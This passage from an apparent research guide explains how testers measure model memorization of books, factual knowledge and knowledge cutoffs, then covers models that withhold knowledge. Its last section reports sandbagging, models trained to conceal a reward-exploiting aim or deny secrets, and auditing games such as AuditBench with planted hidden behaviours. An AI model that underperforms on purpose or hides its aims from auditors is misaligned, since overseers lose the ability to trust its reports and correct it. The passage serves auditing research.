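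The table does not rank the models by how much they memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of chapter one. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter, so the 4% for GPT-4.1 partly reflects where it began refusing.

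Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% recall for *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book. Its continuation had the right characters and a pale figure stepping out of the trees, but the sentences weren't from the book. A tester judging by eye might have mistaken it for extracted text.

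The result for *The Duchess War* matters most to the novelist, because this 2012 novel is in Books3 but is far less famous than the others. The first phase failed on it with all four models. It also failed on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which Ahmed and colleagues included as a control because it came out in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. So the test did not distinguish a book in a widely used pirate library from one that none of the models could have been trained on.

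These figures are for models from 2025. The procedure still worked on some of the four systems on December 9, 2025, but later models may differ in their training data, refusals and filters. An expert has to run the procedure on a current model before making a claim about it.

### Recall that refusals conceal

Because of GPT-4.1's refusals, we don't know how much more it could have reproduced. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books restored their ability to reproduce text from others. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books. After fine-tuning, the longest passage from any of the three models exceeded 460 words and came from a book outside the fine-tuning data.

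Llama 3.1 405B allows a cleaner comparison because Meta released versions from before and after its chatbot training. The earlier version reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row. Chatbot training suppressed most of the model's recall, but fine-tuning restored much of it, so chatbot training can hide memorized text without removing it.

The paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues collected 100 replies to each prompt, which summarized the events of a passage in order. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within any run of five or more words that also appeared in any reply, after removing five-word phrases already in the prompt.

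Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this procedure cannot support the claim. (Cooper is also an author of the study of the four commercial models, which uses a stricter measure.) Any fluent writer might produce a phrase like "two cups on the table", and the replies contained about 100 times as much text as the book, so some phrases could match by chance. Also, if the summary in a prompt mentions the heroine, a lantern and a walk to the harbour, a model may write "carried the lantern down to the harbour" without having memorized anything. Removing exact five-word overlaps with the prompt does not remove such matches.

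Some of the paper's own results support the objection. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no reply matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real books. Its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest matching run stayed at 18 words.

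Cooper also complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A version that reports the lengths shows how much the results depend on the minimum length counted. When the fine-tuning and test books had different authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying 48.5% by 5.6% suggests that these long runs covered roughly 3% of an average book. Some books were far above that average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of 50 words or more.

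Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing books with replies generated for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, about a third of the 35.2% they found when the fine-tuning and test books shared an author. That comparison may understate the problem, because a summary of one book cannot leak the wording of another. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training cutoffs, which would measure coincidence and leakage together. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction, and an expert could reasonably cite those and leave out the coverage figure.

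Gemini's filter often returned an empty reply with a recitation flag that identified the book and the position of the match. Unlike an ordinary refusal, such a flag suggests that the model had begun to reproduce the book, so a tester should save it.

### Why a match needs a comparison

Cooper and colleagues explain when a match is evidence of memorization. Their central idea is the matched comparison, in which researchers run exactly the same procedure on texts that the model certainly did not train on, and claim memorization only when the tested text does better than those do.

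They first illustrate this with a deliberately invalid test, in which they asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages pasted into the prompt. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data exactly, which might look impressive on its own, but it also reproduced 70.6% of passages written after its training cutoff. A reader can tell from the similar rates that the test doesn't measure memorization, even without working out why.

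A published method has a similar flaw. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) use software to search for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, they conclude that the model memorized the sentence, reasoning that the information missing from the prompt must have come from the weights.

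Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly modified version of the test to Llama 2 13B. The search found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson that begins "You're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario". Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Meta released the model. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, since people quote it so often, but passing this test does not show that it did.

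The Brunson prompt succeeded partly because it contained several words from the remark itself, so a penalty for overlapping words might fix that case. But the Gretzky prompt shared no words with its target, so a tester who looked only at famous quotations would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Putting a number on the comparison

To make the comparison precise, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, which ranks the text under test among the controls. Every text gets a score for how readily the model produces it. With N control texts, the p-value is

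p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

The score can be a probability or a count of successes, so a tester who sees only the model's text can use the formula. Suppose the novelist's expert takes one passage from the novel and, as controls, 19 from similar novels published after the model's cutoff. The expert prompts the model 100 times with the opening of each passage and counts how often it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. It does so six times for the novel's passage, once for one control and never for the other 18.

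No control scored six or higher, so p = (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. If one control had also come back six times, the tie would have raised p to 2/20, or 0.10. If the novel's passage had never come back, all 19 controls would have scored at least as high, and p would have been 20/20, or 1.

The number of controls limits how small the p-value can be. With 19 controls, it cannot fall below 0.05, even if the model recites the passage every time. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 controls, and reaching 0.001 takes 999.

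Testing many passages requires still more controls. An expert who tests 20 passages and wants at most a 5% chance of making any false claim should require p ≤ 0.05/20, or 0.0025, for each passage, which takes at least 399 controls.

The p-value is a valid error rate only if an unseen passage from the novel would score like another random control. If the controls are harder to predict than the novel, perhaps because their prose is odder or they contain more invented names, the test will produce too many false positives. It will miss real memorization if some controls contain old text that the model trained on. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among 5,000 Wikipedia controls, although all came from pages dated after the cutoff. At the strictest setting, removing those 12 raised their estimate of the share of passages memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%.

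The novelist chose this book because they wrote it, not at random, so the objection to control texts for membership scores applies here too. But the gap between the book and its controls is larger here. Although more polished prose might make a book's average loss slightly lower than that of its controls, it will not make a model produce a particular 200 words from page 212.

### How long a match has to be

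OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers can measure how often a match is misleading. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the 32-billion-parameter base model and 5,000 from pages dated 2024, after the model's cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding to generate the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| Length of match | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of member matches |
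|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

The floor comes from the same formula as the p-value. At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls, and (1 + 91)/5,001 is 1.84%. A researcher who tested only members would have reported an extraction rate of 7.54%, but about 24% of those matches are not evidence of memorization, because the same procedure also produces matches for about 1.8% of texts the model never saw. The researcher cannot tell from these figures which matches are misleading.

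At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, and that passage contained text from before the cutoff, so the true floor is probably below 0.04%. This supports the usual rule that a match must be at least 50 tokens long to count as extraction. The floor rises quickly for shorter matches, reaching about 22% at three tokens.

Exact probabilities show the effect of length even more clearly. Cooper and colleagues set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag about 0.1% of controls. A 10-token continuation then needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089. Suppose a tester gets a 10-token phrase back in 90 of 100 attempts, and a 50-token passage back once. By these thresholds, the single long match is better evidence of memorization. A 50-token passage with a probability at the threshold would have less than a 0.1% chance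 of appearing even once in 100 attempts. The thresholds apply only to this model and to Wikipedia text, so testing a novel requires new ones.

Cooper and colleagues found fewer matches when they tested 50 tokens than when they tested 10. But after they subtracted the expected false positives, their estimate of the share of members memorized was higher with 50 tokens (2.64%) than with 10 (1.06%).

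### Text the model supposedly never saw

Some researchers doubt that even a long match proves anything about the training data. *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* (2025) reports that a model retrained without certain texts could still complete some of them word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) also questions whether extraction is reliable evidence. A developer's lawyer could use this work to argue that a model might recite the novel without having trained on it.

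Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training data from the texts it treated as unseen, so a model that completes one of these texts may have memorized a near-duplicate of it. They also reject the comparison with a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type any text by luck. The useful comparison is between the number of attempts a model needs to produce a text and the number it needs for similar text it has not seen, and these can differ by many orders of magnitude.

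The reply persuasively defends extraction as evidence of memorization, but it relies on counting near-duplicates as members, which limits what a match can prove. If the chatbot recites page 212, its developer very probably trained it on the words of that page in some form. The match does not show whether those words came from the pirated ebook, a licensed copy or a fan's blog.

Liu and colleagues tried to narrow down the source of the passages they extracted. They searched two public collections of web text, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the 50 longest passages from each book. About 61% of the passages were missing, including about 90% of those longer than 150 words. They concluded that the developers had probably trained on complete pirated books. But when they ignored differences in case and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages over 150 words were missing. Most of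 the long passages were therefore on the web in some form, and the two collections are only a sample of what a commercial developer might have used. 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate library, which supports their conclusion but shows only that copies were available.

There is less of this ambiguity for an obscure novel with few quotations online, but a match is also less likely. Across the 81 books, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between their coverage measure and a book's number of ratings on the reader site Goodreads. Coverage is a flawed measure, as explained above, but the positive correlation is consistent with the failure on *The Duchess War*.

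### Memorized but out of reach

A model can assign a passage a probability far too high for unseen text and still almost never produce it. Cooper and colleagues measured this gap in whole books. They compared four books from Books3 with books the same writers published after the training cutoff of Llama 3.1 70B. They used the model's weights to compute the probability of every 50-token passage, given the 50 tokens before it.

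For each pair, they set the threshold for the earlier book at the highest probability that any passage in the later book reached. They first had to remove old text from the later books, which served as controls. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen.

| Book | Control | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|
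| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | Practically none |

The thresholds range from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, the highest probabilities that ordinary unseen prose by the same author reached, so even a passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ stands out. The method does not guarantee a false-positive rate, because passages in a single book overlap and resemble one another. However, the results held up reasonably well when Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000. *The Da Vinci Code* still came out at 55.6% and *The Hunger Games* at 46.4%.

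Someone who can only sample text will find much less memorized text. A tester needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with probability p, so with 100,000 attempts per passage, they can expect to find passages with probabilities of about 0.00003 or more. In *The Da Vinci Code*, those passages cover 12.3% of the text, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. The other memorized passages have probabilities as low as the threshold of 10⁻²¹. Finding one at that threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

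Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that beats the matched controls and that a tester can produce within a realistic number of attempts. On this definition, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim, while 68.5% is memorized. Sampling would reveal less than a fifth of the memorized text, even for a bestseller, in a model with no refusals or filters, with 100,000 attempts at every passage.

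The novelist can't afford even that budget. A 100,000-token novel divides into 2,000 passages of 50 tokens. At GPT-6.1 Sol's launch prices, with 200 input and 200 output tokens per request, 100,000 attempts at every passage would cost about $480,000. A hundred attempts at each would cost about $480, and testing an equal number of control passages would cost about the same again. But a hundred attempts would reliably find only passages with a probability of about 3% or more. Spending a thousand times as much lowers that limit to 0.003%, which is still 16 orders of magnitude above the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*. The sensible plan is to try every passage a few times and save the larger budgets for any that come back partly right. Someone with the weights could score all 2,000 passages in one pass through the book, including those too improbable to find by sampling.

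## Estimating which facts a model knows

A model may know the name of the ferryman on page 212 of the novel even if it cannot recite the page. Knowledge of facts matters outside copyright too. A bank deploying a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot knows the current tax rules, and a researcher testing a model's forecasts on past data needs to know whether the model already knows the outcomes. The tester first has to decide what counts as knowing a fact.

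### Four meanings of "knows"

Suppose the ferryman's name is Tomas Reik and no review mentions him. Here are invented results from four tests of that one fact:

| Meaning of "knows" | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer once | Ask for the name 20 times | Right 3 times | Knows |
| Gives it reliably across wordings | Ask in four wordings, 20 times each | Right 3, 0, 1 and 0 times | Does not know |
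| Ranks it above wrong answers | Offer four names in shuffled order, 20 times | Picks Reik 18 times | Knows |
| Can use it in reasoning | Ask 20 times whether his surname comes before "Marsh" in the alphabet | Right 11 times | Does not know |

Researchers disagree about when a model counts as knowing a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports that early studies counted a fact as known if the model filled in one blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". The paper asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) require the model to answer each of four questions about a fact correctly most of the time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge by how the model ranks possible answers.

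If knowing a fact means that the weights encode it and some prompt can bring it out, three correct answers in 20 are enough to show that the model knows it, because a model is very unlikely to guess "Tomas Reik" that often. A company that relies on the answers needs the model to answer correctly and reliably.

### Open questions, multiple choice and guessing

Open questions are hard to answer by luck, but they can miss facts that the model would identify in a multiple-choice question. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning cut a model's accuracy on open trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. A tester who used only open questions might have concluded that the training had erased the facts.

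Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on the direction of the question. A model may know where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse on such reversed questions when it had to produce the answer (74% against 82.9%). With multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models tested.

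Multiple choice lets the model score by guessing. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among m options, its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (s − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

Corrected for random guessing, a score of 70% on a four-option test implies that the model knows (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, of the answers. The correction magnifies sampling error. With 100 questions, the standard error grows from 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, so the known share could plausibly be from 48% to 72%.

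The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If it can rule out two options on every question it doesn't know, it guesses right half the time, and the same 70% accuracy means it knows only 40% of the answers. If famous but wrong options mislead it so that it guesses right only 10% of the time, it knows 67%.

It is safer to measure the guessing rate on questions whose answers the model cannot know. For the novelist, the same question writer could write questions about similar novels published after the model's release.

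### Repeated answers, wordings and reasoning

Calderon and colleagues designed a query-only test that separates facts a model has stored from facts it can recall:

1. Take a fact from Wikipedia and give the model the text leading up to it. Ask the model to complete the sentence or answer a question about it.
2. Ask four questions about the fact without that text, two in each direction.
3. Collect eight answers to every question and count it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are correct.
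4. Call the fact encoded if the model passes either test in step 1, and known if it passes all four in step 2.

The test covered 2,150 facts and cost about $500 to run on a leading model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Recall failed most often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, but directly recalled only 63.3% of those. Asking a model a plain question about an obscure novel may therefore miss much of what it knows.

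Part of the gap comes from how encoding and recall are defined. Suppose a model answers every question about a fact correctly 60% of the time. With eight answers per question, it has an 84% chance of passing at least one of the two encoding tests but only a 12% chance of passing all four recall tests. The fact will usually look stored but inaccessible, even though the model is equally accurate on every question. Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately, because a model that knows a fact should still answer correctly when the question is reworded, and their findings held at other pass marks.

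Different wordings had no significant effect on the overall results. But a model can still pass the test for a fact in one wording and fail it in another, since such differences can cancel out on average, so anyone testing a single fact should use several wordings.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact, because the right answer may just have a low probability, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) points out. Repeated sampling or reasoning can find it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of those they had not encoded. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, models don't recall facts as well as they can, so a tester should also try telling the model to think step by step.

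However, reasoning can make a model's answers a less reliable test of what it knows. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's final answer is more likely to be wrong when the model invents facts while reasoning. A model may also use reasoning to derive an answer it never stored. With models that always reason, such as GPT-6 Astra, a tester cannot separate direct recall from recall with reasoning.

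A hint can help too. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that supplying only the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 open models made on longer answers. A random first token lowered accuracy. Their method requires writing the start of the model's reply, which many commercial interfaces don't support. The novelist's expert could instead put the first letters of the name in the question. A hint also makes guessing easier, so the control questions need the same kind of hint.

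### Agreement and confidence

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still measure how consistently the model answers. Semantic entropy, one of the measures that *LUMOS* (2026) surveys, groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose that, in ten answers, the model says "Reik" or "Tomas Reik" seven times, "Jonas Weil" twice and "Peter Holm" once. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Grouping by meaning keeps "Reik" and "Tomas Reik" from counting as a disagreement.

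Low entropy does not show that the answer is true, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy and two other output-based measures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their AUCs for separating right answers from wrong ones were only 0.44–0.64. One of them, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Its AUC reached 0.93–0.95 on three ordinary benchmarks.

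Asking the model whether it knows something works less well. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 2,226 dated facts about US prices, interest rates and central bank decisions. They offered each possible answer twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts. In a separate test on a harder subset, it answered 76% correctly. In that subset, it said it did not know 46% of the facts from the period it had knowledge of, but it got 75% of those right. It got 33% of later facts right, and it could only guess those. If 33% is the guessing rate, GPT-5 knew about (0.75 − 0.33)/0.67 = 63% of the facts it had said it did not know. This estimate is too high if knowing the neighbouring months helped it guess.

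Some small models overstate what they know. Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of the facts but answered only 36% correctly, not far above the 27% expected by chance. Telling a model to answer as of a past date doesn't remove its knowledge. With that instruction, GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

### Facts that show up inside the model but not in its answers

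With log-probabilities, a tester can rank candidate answers by how likely the model is to generate them. Someone with the weights can also train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues compared the two methods in *Inside-Out*. They measured a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scored higher.

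One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
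| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The full study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer by hand if the model had not produced it. The probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

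For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no correct variant had appeared and that the true answer had a probability below 1%. Someone who could only sample answers would probably have concluded that the model did not know these facts.

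Later studies question what probes measure and how often a tester needs one. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that read a different model's internal activity mostly did just as well, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Probes that read the model's own activity did better only on factual questions where the models differed, by about 5%. Some probes may therefore mainly detect hard questions. Question difficulty doesn't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, however, because that study compared answers to the same question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more relevant objection. It found that internal activity looks much the same when a model recalls a fact and when it produces a false answer from a strong association.

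Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model always answered "yes", although only half of the conclusions followed. Yet the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for an internal probe. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in AUC was only 0.008.

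This is good evidence that log-probabilities can replace a probe on some tasks, but the task tested logic rather than recall. A constant bias towards "yes" also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because it would affect all the candidate answers equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Calderon and colleagues suggest instead that the right context would bring out hidden facts. If so, queries could recover many of them. None of these studies repeated the 40% measurement on a larger model, so the size of the gap in a commercial model is unknown.

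P(True) was the best output-based score for every model and type of question in *Inside-Out*, so a tester should ask the model to judge answers as well as produce them. With text-only access, the novelist's expert can ask the model many times whether the ferryman is Tomas Reik, then compare how often it says yes with how often it says yes to false names. If it says yes to every name, the expert should ask it to choose among them.

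### Estimating a knowledge cutoff

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model's knowledge may end earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used the probabilities models assign to text to estimate when their knowledge ends. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and computed each model's average perplexity on each month's versions. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it is lower when the model predicts the text better. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

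For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the method gave a date of March 2020, which matches the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from 2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions before 2023, because web archives contain many old copies and the developers' deduplication missed them.

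This method needs the probability of supplied text. With text-only access, a tester can ask about dated events and look for the point where accuracy falls. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, chosen because nobody could have answered them reliably before the event. An algorithm then looked for sudden drops in the scores. Here are some of their results, which cover models from 2024 and 2025:

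| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

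Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may reflect two phases of training. But at least 13 models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, which seems more likely to come from changes in the questions or in web data that the companies share. A tester can check for such changes by running the same questions on a model with a much later cutoff.

The estimated cutoff also depends on the kind of fact tested. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of monthly financial figures ended in mid-2021, about two years before its last drop in accuracy on news questions. In *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), a test built around economic decisions put some models' cutoffs up to eight months before the dates their developers gave. Jia reported no cutoff for three small models because their recall was no better than chance. A full audit of a mid-priced commercial model cost $19–30.

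Measured cutoffs are probably early partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains relatively little about the final months it covers. The developer may therefore have used text from after the measured cutoff. The novelist's expert should choose control novels published after the model's release and any later update, instead of relying on the measured date.

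### Four confounds

| Confound | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | The model answers questions about last week's news | Use the API with no tools enabled, and include such questions as a check |
| Inference from related facts | Accuracy is high only where the usual pattern holds | Keep only questions where following the pattern gives a wrong answer |
| Refusals | "I don't know" becomes more common, but wrong answers don't | Count refusals separately, then require a best guess |
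| Wording | The model passes in one wording and fails in another | Fix several wordings and both directions in advance, and score facts instead of questions |

A model can get a large share of its correct answers by inference. Qian and colleagues excluded the 47% of their numerical questions that could be answered by repeating the previous month's value. "Unchanged" was the right answer for 78% of the central bank decisions, so they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates, then averaged the three.

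Refusals can make a model's knowledge seem to end earlier than it does. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), fine-tuned models refused 54% of questions about the latest recurring events, such as who currently holds a title. Pęzik and colleagues instructed models to say when they didn't know, and GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions after its measured cutoff. Such a high refusal rate could reflect training to refuse as well as missing knowledge.

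For the novelist, the main source of inference is reviews. The expert could write 50 four-option questions about details that reviews mention, 50 about details that they don't, and 50 about new novels that the model can't have seen. Suppose the scores are 80%, 45% and 35%. If 35% is the guessing rate, the model knows about 69% of the reviewed details and 15% of the unreviewed ones. But the 15% estimate rests on a 10-point difference, which is only about one standard error, so the model may know none of the unreviewed details. For a 10-point difference to reach two standard errors, the expert would need about 190 questions on unreviewed details and another 190 on new novels.

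## Looking for knowledge that a model withholds

The tests of factual knowledge above assume that a model answers as well as it can, but sometimes it doesn't. A chatbot may say that it has never heard of the novel and then pick the ferryman's name from a list. A safety evaluator may wonder whether a low score on a test of dangerous skills is genuine. There are several possible causes:

| Cause | What the tester may see | What helps to identify it |
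|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines wherever it runs | Sending the same request through the API with no system prompt |
| The deployer's instructions | The model declines in one product only | Comparing the app with the API |
| A trained-in secret or aim | The model denies something that its other answers depend on | Comparing direct questions with indirect ones |
| Deliberate underperformance | Wrong answers that look like honest mistakes | Often nothing in the text, though further training can help |

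Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) point out that it can arise without the model planning it. A developer may try to remove a dangerous skill with training that only suppresses it. Training a model not to refuse may teach it to give poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail safety tests.

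Ordinary recall failures, such as those Calderon and colleagues measured, can look like any of these. To show that a model is withholding knowledge of a subject, a tester therefore needs evidence that it reveals less about that subject than about others it knows equally well.

### Searching with queries alone

Asking a model directly whether it is hiding something is easy but unreliable, because whatever makes it withhold a fact may also make it deny doing so. Testers therefore ask indirect questions, whose answers depend on the hidden fact without naming it, and check whether the answers are consistent. They can also have a second model, called an auditing agent, hold many varied conversations with the first and follow up on anything odd.

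Suppose the expert asks the chatbot in 20 conversations whether it knows the novel, and it says no every time. The expert then gives it 50 four-option questions about details that no review mentions, and it gets 30 right. On 50 matching questions about new novels that it cannot have seen, it gets 18 right. The gap of 24 percentage points is about two and a half standard errors, so the denials are probably wrong.

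The expert should find other obscure novels on which the chatbot scores about 60% and ask whether it knows them. If it denies knowing those too, it may be bad at connecting a title with what it learned. If it acknowledges most of them, something specific to this book is probably suppressing the answer. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the model's training, a hidden instruction or a filter.

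### Planting a secret and trying to find it

When a search of a commercial model finds nothing, the search may have failed or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden property and another team, which doesn't know the property, looks for it. Because the first team knows the property, it can judge whether the search succeeded.

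In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams audited a model that aimed to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and had been trained to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much each kind of access contributes.

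Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared query-only methods with methods that examine a model's internal activity. They trained models to use a secret in their answers but to deny knowing it. A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from a single exchange. The table gives the results when the auditor started from direct questions about the secret:

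| Secret | Best query-only methods | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | Over 90% success | Better than reading the answer alone, but below the best query-only methods |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Over 90% success | Better than reading the answer alone, but below the best query-only methods |
| A secret word | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |

The successful query-only methods had the model continue a reply that the tester had begun, or write the user's next message instead of its own. Internal methods had a disadvantage on direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer them without using the secret, which leaves little to detect. They helped more on ordinary questions, where the model had to use the secret to answer.

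The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and a guess about the user's gender is right half the time by chance. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is a secret, let alone what kind.

### The same comparison on 56 models

AuditBench covers a wider range of hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour with either documents describing it or sample conversations showing it. They also used either a weaker or a stronger form of training not to confess the behaviour, which made four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

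The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate | Available through a typical commercial chat interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including system prompts | 35.5% | Yes |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% | Yes |
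| Chat, plus automated batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% | Rarely |
| Chat, plus automated batches of user messages for the model to write | 53.2% | Rarely |
| Chat, plus automated batches of replies for the model to finish | 51.6% | Rarely |
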